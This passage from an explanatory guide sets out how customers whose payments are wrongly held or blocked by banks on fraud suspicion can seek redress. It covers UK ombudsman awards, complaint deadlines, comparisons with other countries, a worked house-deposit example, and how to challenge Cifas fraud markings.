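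In *DRN-5917432*, the ombudsman ordered Barclays to pay the whole charge and £100 for distress. The customer would have sent the money earlier if Barclays had warned him that the solicitor's bank might stop it. Without the guarantee, his claim against Barclays would have been much weaker. He would also have struggled to claim against the solicitor's bank, because he was not its customer.

### What distress is worth

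The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience* gives typical ranges:

| Effect of the mistake | Typical award |
|---|---|
| A small, one-off problem that the bank quickly puts right | An apology or less than £100 |
| Some distress or inconvenience, often lasting days or weeks | £100 to £300 |
| Considerable distress or significant disruption, usually over weeks or months, or a serious short-term effect | £300 to £750 |
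| Substantial distress, often with serious disruption over many months, or a substantial short-term effect | £750 to £1,500 |
| Sustained distress or severe, lasting disruption | £1,500 to £5,000 |
| The most extreme effects | More than £5,000 |

These awards cover only the effects of a bank's mistake and are not meant to punish the bank. In *DRN-5568686*, a Halifax customer spent six hours trying to make a payment, but the bank's only error was to block his online banking and fail to notice this before he left the branch. The ombudsman did not compensate him for the rest of the ordeal, and he kept the £125 Halifax had already paid.

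An honest customer can lose an afternoon to a fraud check and receive no compensation if the check was reasonable. Banks therefore have little financial reason to avoid false positives. They have more to gain from answering customers' calls and keeping proper records than from raising the threshold at which they block payments.

### Deadlines and binding decisions

A British customer must complain to the bank first. Under the FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, the bank has 15 business days to give a final answer to a complaint about its duties under payment law, or 35 in exceptional circumstances beyond its control. It has eight weeks for most other complaints. The customer then normally has six months to go to the ombudsman, whose service is free.

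The ombudsman's final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. For complaints referred since April 2026 about recent events, the ombudsman can order the bank to pay up to £455,000, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Understanding compensation for financial loss*. It can recommend more, but the bank may refuse to pay the excess. A customer who accepts a decision generally cannot sue for the rest of the loss, so someone with a large claim should take legal advice before accepting.

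A bill before Parliament would align the fair and reasonable test more closely with the FCA's rules, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026). The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill had passed the Lords and was in the Commons on 27 November. The change might help banks defend their fraud checks, but customers could still challenge poor handling under the Consumer Duty, which is also an FCA rule.

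Other countries offer different routes.

| Country | Bank's usual deadline | Next step | Does the result bind the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases | Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman | Yes, subject to appeal to the High Court |
| Portugal | The same | Consumer arbitration | Yes; for claims up to €5,000, the consumer can require the bank to take part |
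| France | The same | The bank's mediator | No |
| Australia | 30 days | Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) | Yes, if the customer accepts |
| India | 30 days | Reserve Bank of India's ombudsman | Yes, if the customer accepts, though the bank can usually appeal |
| Brazil | 10 business days for the bank's internal ombudsman | A court, including a small-claims court | Yes |

EU payment law sets the bank's deadline and requires member states to provide out-of-court bodies, but it does not make their decisions binding everywhere. The Lisbon homeowner could take a claim over her €4,000 payment to binding arbitration. The Lyon roofer is worse off because French consumer mediation does not normally cover business accounts. In Ireland, small companies can use the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, which rejected one company's complaint that its bank had failed to process its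 instructions (*Decision Reference 2025-0204*, 2025).

AFCA also decides what is fair in all the circumstances, but limits compensation for indirect financial loss to just over A$6,000 per claim. Losses from a failed house purchase could easily count as indirect and be subject to that limit. A separate limit of the same size applies to distress and other non-financial loss. Once Australia's scam framework applies to banks, they will also be able to cite its conditional immunity.

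The Indian ombudsman can award up to ₹3 million for consequential loss and up to ₹300,000 for lost time, expense and distress under the scheme in force since July 2026. The scheme excludes complaints about a bank's commercial judgment, so a customer would do better to frame her complaint as a failure of service, such as an unexplained delay, than simply as disagreement with the bank's risk assessment.

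In Brazil the central bank passes complaints on to banks but does not award compensation, so a customer who wants compensation has to sue. Consumer law makes banks strictly liable for defective services, so the customer must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence. Courts can also award *dano moral*, compensation for non-financial harm. A bank that released the money within the 72 hours allowed for a precautionary block can argue that it used a lawful power. That defence fails if the bank kept the money longer, and is weaker if the bank never told the recipient about the block.

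### A £20,000 house deposit

Suppose that on a Monday morning a buyer in Leeds orders an instant payment of £20,000 to her solicitor for the deposit on a new house. Her agreement with the developer requires the money by noon on Wednesday. If the money is late, she owes £150 and the developer may sell to someone else. Her bank's fraud model flags the payment, and the bank holds it until Thursday. By then the developer has found another buyer. She has wasted £900 on a survey and mortgage fees, and a similar house costs £10,000 more.

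| Loss | Legal route | What she must prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150 late-payment charge | Payment Services Regulations | She owes the charge, and the hold caused it | Good, even if the bank did nothing wrong |
| £900 in wasted costs | Ombudsman, or a court claim for breach of contract | The bank made a mistake or broke the contract, and she would otherwise have bought the house | Good if she can prove the mistake |
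| £10,000 higher price | The same | The same, and that the loss was foreseeable and she took reasonable steps to limit it | Uncertain in court; doubtful with the ombudsman |
| Distress | Ombudsman | The bank made a mistake that affected her by more than a minor annoyance | Perhaps a few hundred pounds |

She can recover the £150 whether or not the hold was lawful. Regulation 94A covers charges caused by a permitted hold. If the hold was not permitted, the payment was late, and regulation 94 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) makes the bank liable for the resulting charges and interest. Her claim would be less certain if the deposit had been due on Monday afternoon, because the bank had until the end of Tuesday to deliver even an ordinary payment.

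To recover the £900, she needs to find out what the bank did and when, so she should ask for its records of the hold, including the times of its calls and the date it cleared the payment. If the bank had no reasonable grounds for suspicion by Tuesday evening, it could not use the power to extend the hold. If it confirmed on Tuesday that the solicitor's account was genuine but did not release the money until Thursday, it held the payment longer than necessary. If it spent those days waiting for her to answer its messages, she will probably lose.

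The £10,000 is the hardest part to recover. The ombudsman refused to compensate the RBS and HSBC customers for increases in property values. The Leeds buyer has a somewhat better argument if she buys a similar house at the higher price, because her loss is then real. A court would still ask whether the bank could have foreseen the loss, and whether she could have paid from another account or asked the developer for more time. Telling the bank about the Wednesday deadline when she orders the payment would help show that the loss was foreseeable, though the bank may argue that only what it knew when she opened the account matters.

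A wrongly blocked customer is unlikely to win damages for distress by suing for breach of contract. Pinsent Masons explains that courts award them only where the contract was meant to provide pleasure, relaxation or peace of mind, and a current account probably doesn't qualify. But if the bank stopped the payment because it held inaccurate data about the customer, as HSBC did about one of its customers, they can claim under data-protection law for distress as well as financial loss.

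### When the recipient is blocked

A payee's rights depend on which bank stopped the payment. If the York roofer's own bank is holding his £4,000, he can complain to that bank and then to the ombudsman. Regulation 94A does not apply, so he must show that the bank made a mistake even to recover a late fee. If the homeowner's bank stopped the payment, his practical remedy is to ask her to pay another way, because he has no contract with her bank.

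A claim in negligence would probably fail too. According to Freshfields (2024), the High Court in *Larsson v Revolut* (2024) rejected a general duty of care owed by payment firms to fraud victims who are not their customers. The roofer's case would be the reverse, with a payee suing the payer's bank, but he would face the same difficulty because he is not that bank's customer.

An employee is better placed if her employer's bank blocks the payroll, because the employer still owes her the wages. If her own bank holds her salary after it arrives, the employer has probably met its obligation to pay her, and she must complain to her bank.

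The form of a business also affects what its owner can claim. The ombudsman can compensate a sole trader for distress. If the roofer trades through a company, the ombudsman can compensate the company for inconvenience but not the roofer for his distress. i-law's *Insurance Law and the Financial Ombudsman Service* says the ombudsman can also compensate for damage to reputation, even where a court would not. That could help a trader whose suppliers heard that his bank had frozen his account.

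Delay is often the best ground for complaint for customers who receive payments, as it is for those who send them. In *DRN-4803241*, the Co-operative Bank froze a couple's account after hearing that the account had received the proceeds of fraud. An investigator thought the freeze was justified but lasted twelve days too long. The bank had paid £100 and offered another £150, which the investigator considered fair, although one of the customers had needed sleeping tablets for the first time.

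### Removing a fraud marking

Releasing a payment does not remove a fraud marking that the bank has placed in a shared database. The main such database in Britain is Cifas's National Fraud Database, which many banks check before they open an account. A marking can stay for up to six years and lead other banks to refuse the customer an account.

A bank needs much stronger evidence to file a Cifas marking than to hold a payment. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud, and evidence clear enough to support a report to the police. A high fraud score does not meet that standard. Nor does the fact that stolen money reached someone's account, because the York roofer, for example, may have received it as payment for honest work.

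He should first ask both Cifas and his bank for the data they hold about him, which they must normally provide within a month. He can then send the bank his invoices and messages from the customer and ask it to remove the marking. If it refuses, the ombudsman can order removal and award compensation, for example if he could not open another account. This complaint is about data rather than a payment, so the bank will probably have eight weeks to answer. He could wait several months for a decision while other banks continue to see the marking.

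Data-protection law gives a wrongly blocked customer another route to redress, which also works in the EU and against a bank where he has no account. He can demand that a bank correct inaccurate data about him or erase data it has no right to keep. The bank must then tell every organisation it shared the data with about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the bank refuses his demand, he can complain to the data-protection regulator or go to court, and can claim compensation if he proves that the bank broke the law and harmed him.

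The success of this claim can depend on how the record is worded. A record that calls the customer a fraudster is inaccurate if he did nothing wrong, but one that says the bank suspected fraud on 3 March may remain accurate even after the bank clears him. In that case, he can ask the bank to add that it found no fraud, and argue that it no longer has a good reason to keep or share the entry. In Brazil, a customer contests a Pix fraud marking under the scheme's own procedure, through the bank that made the marking.
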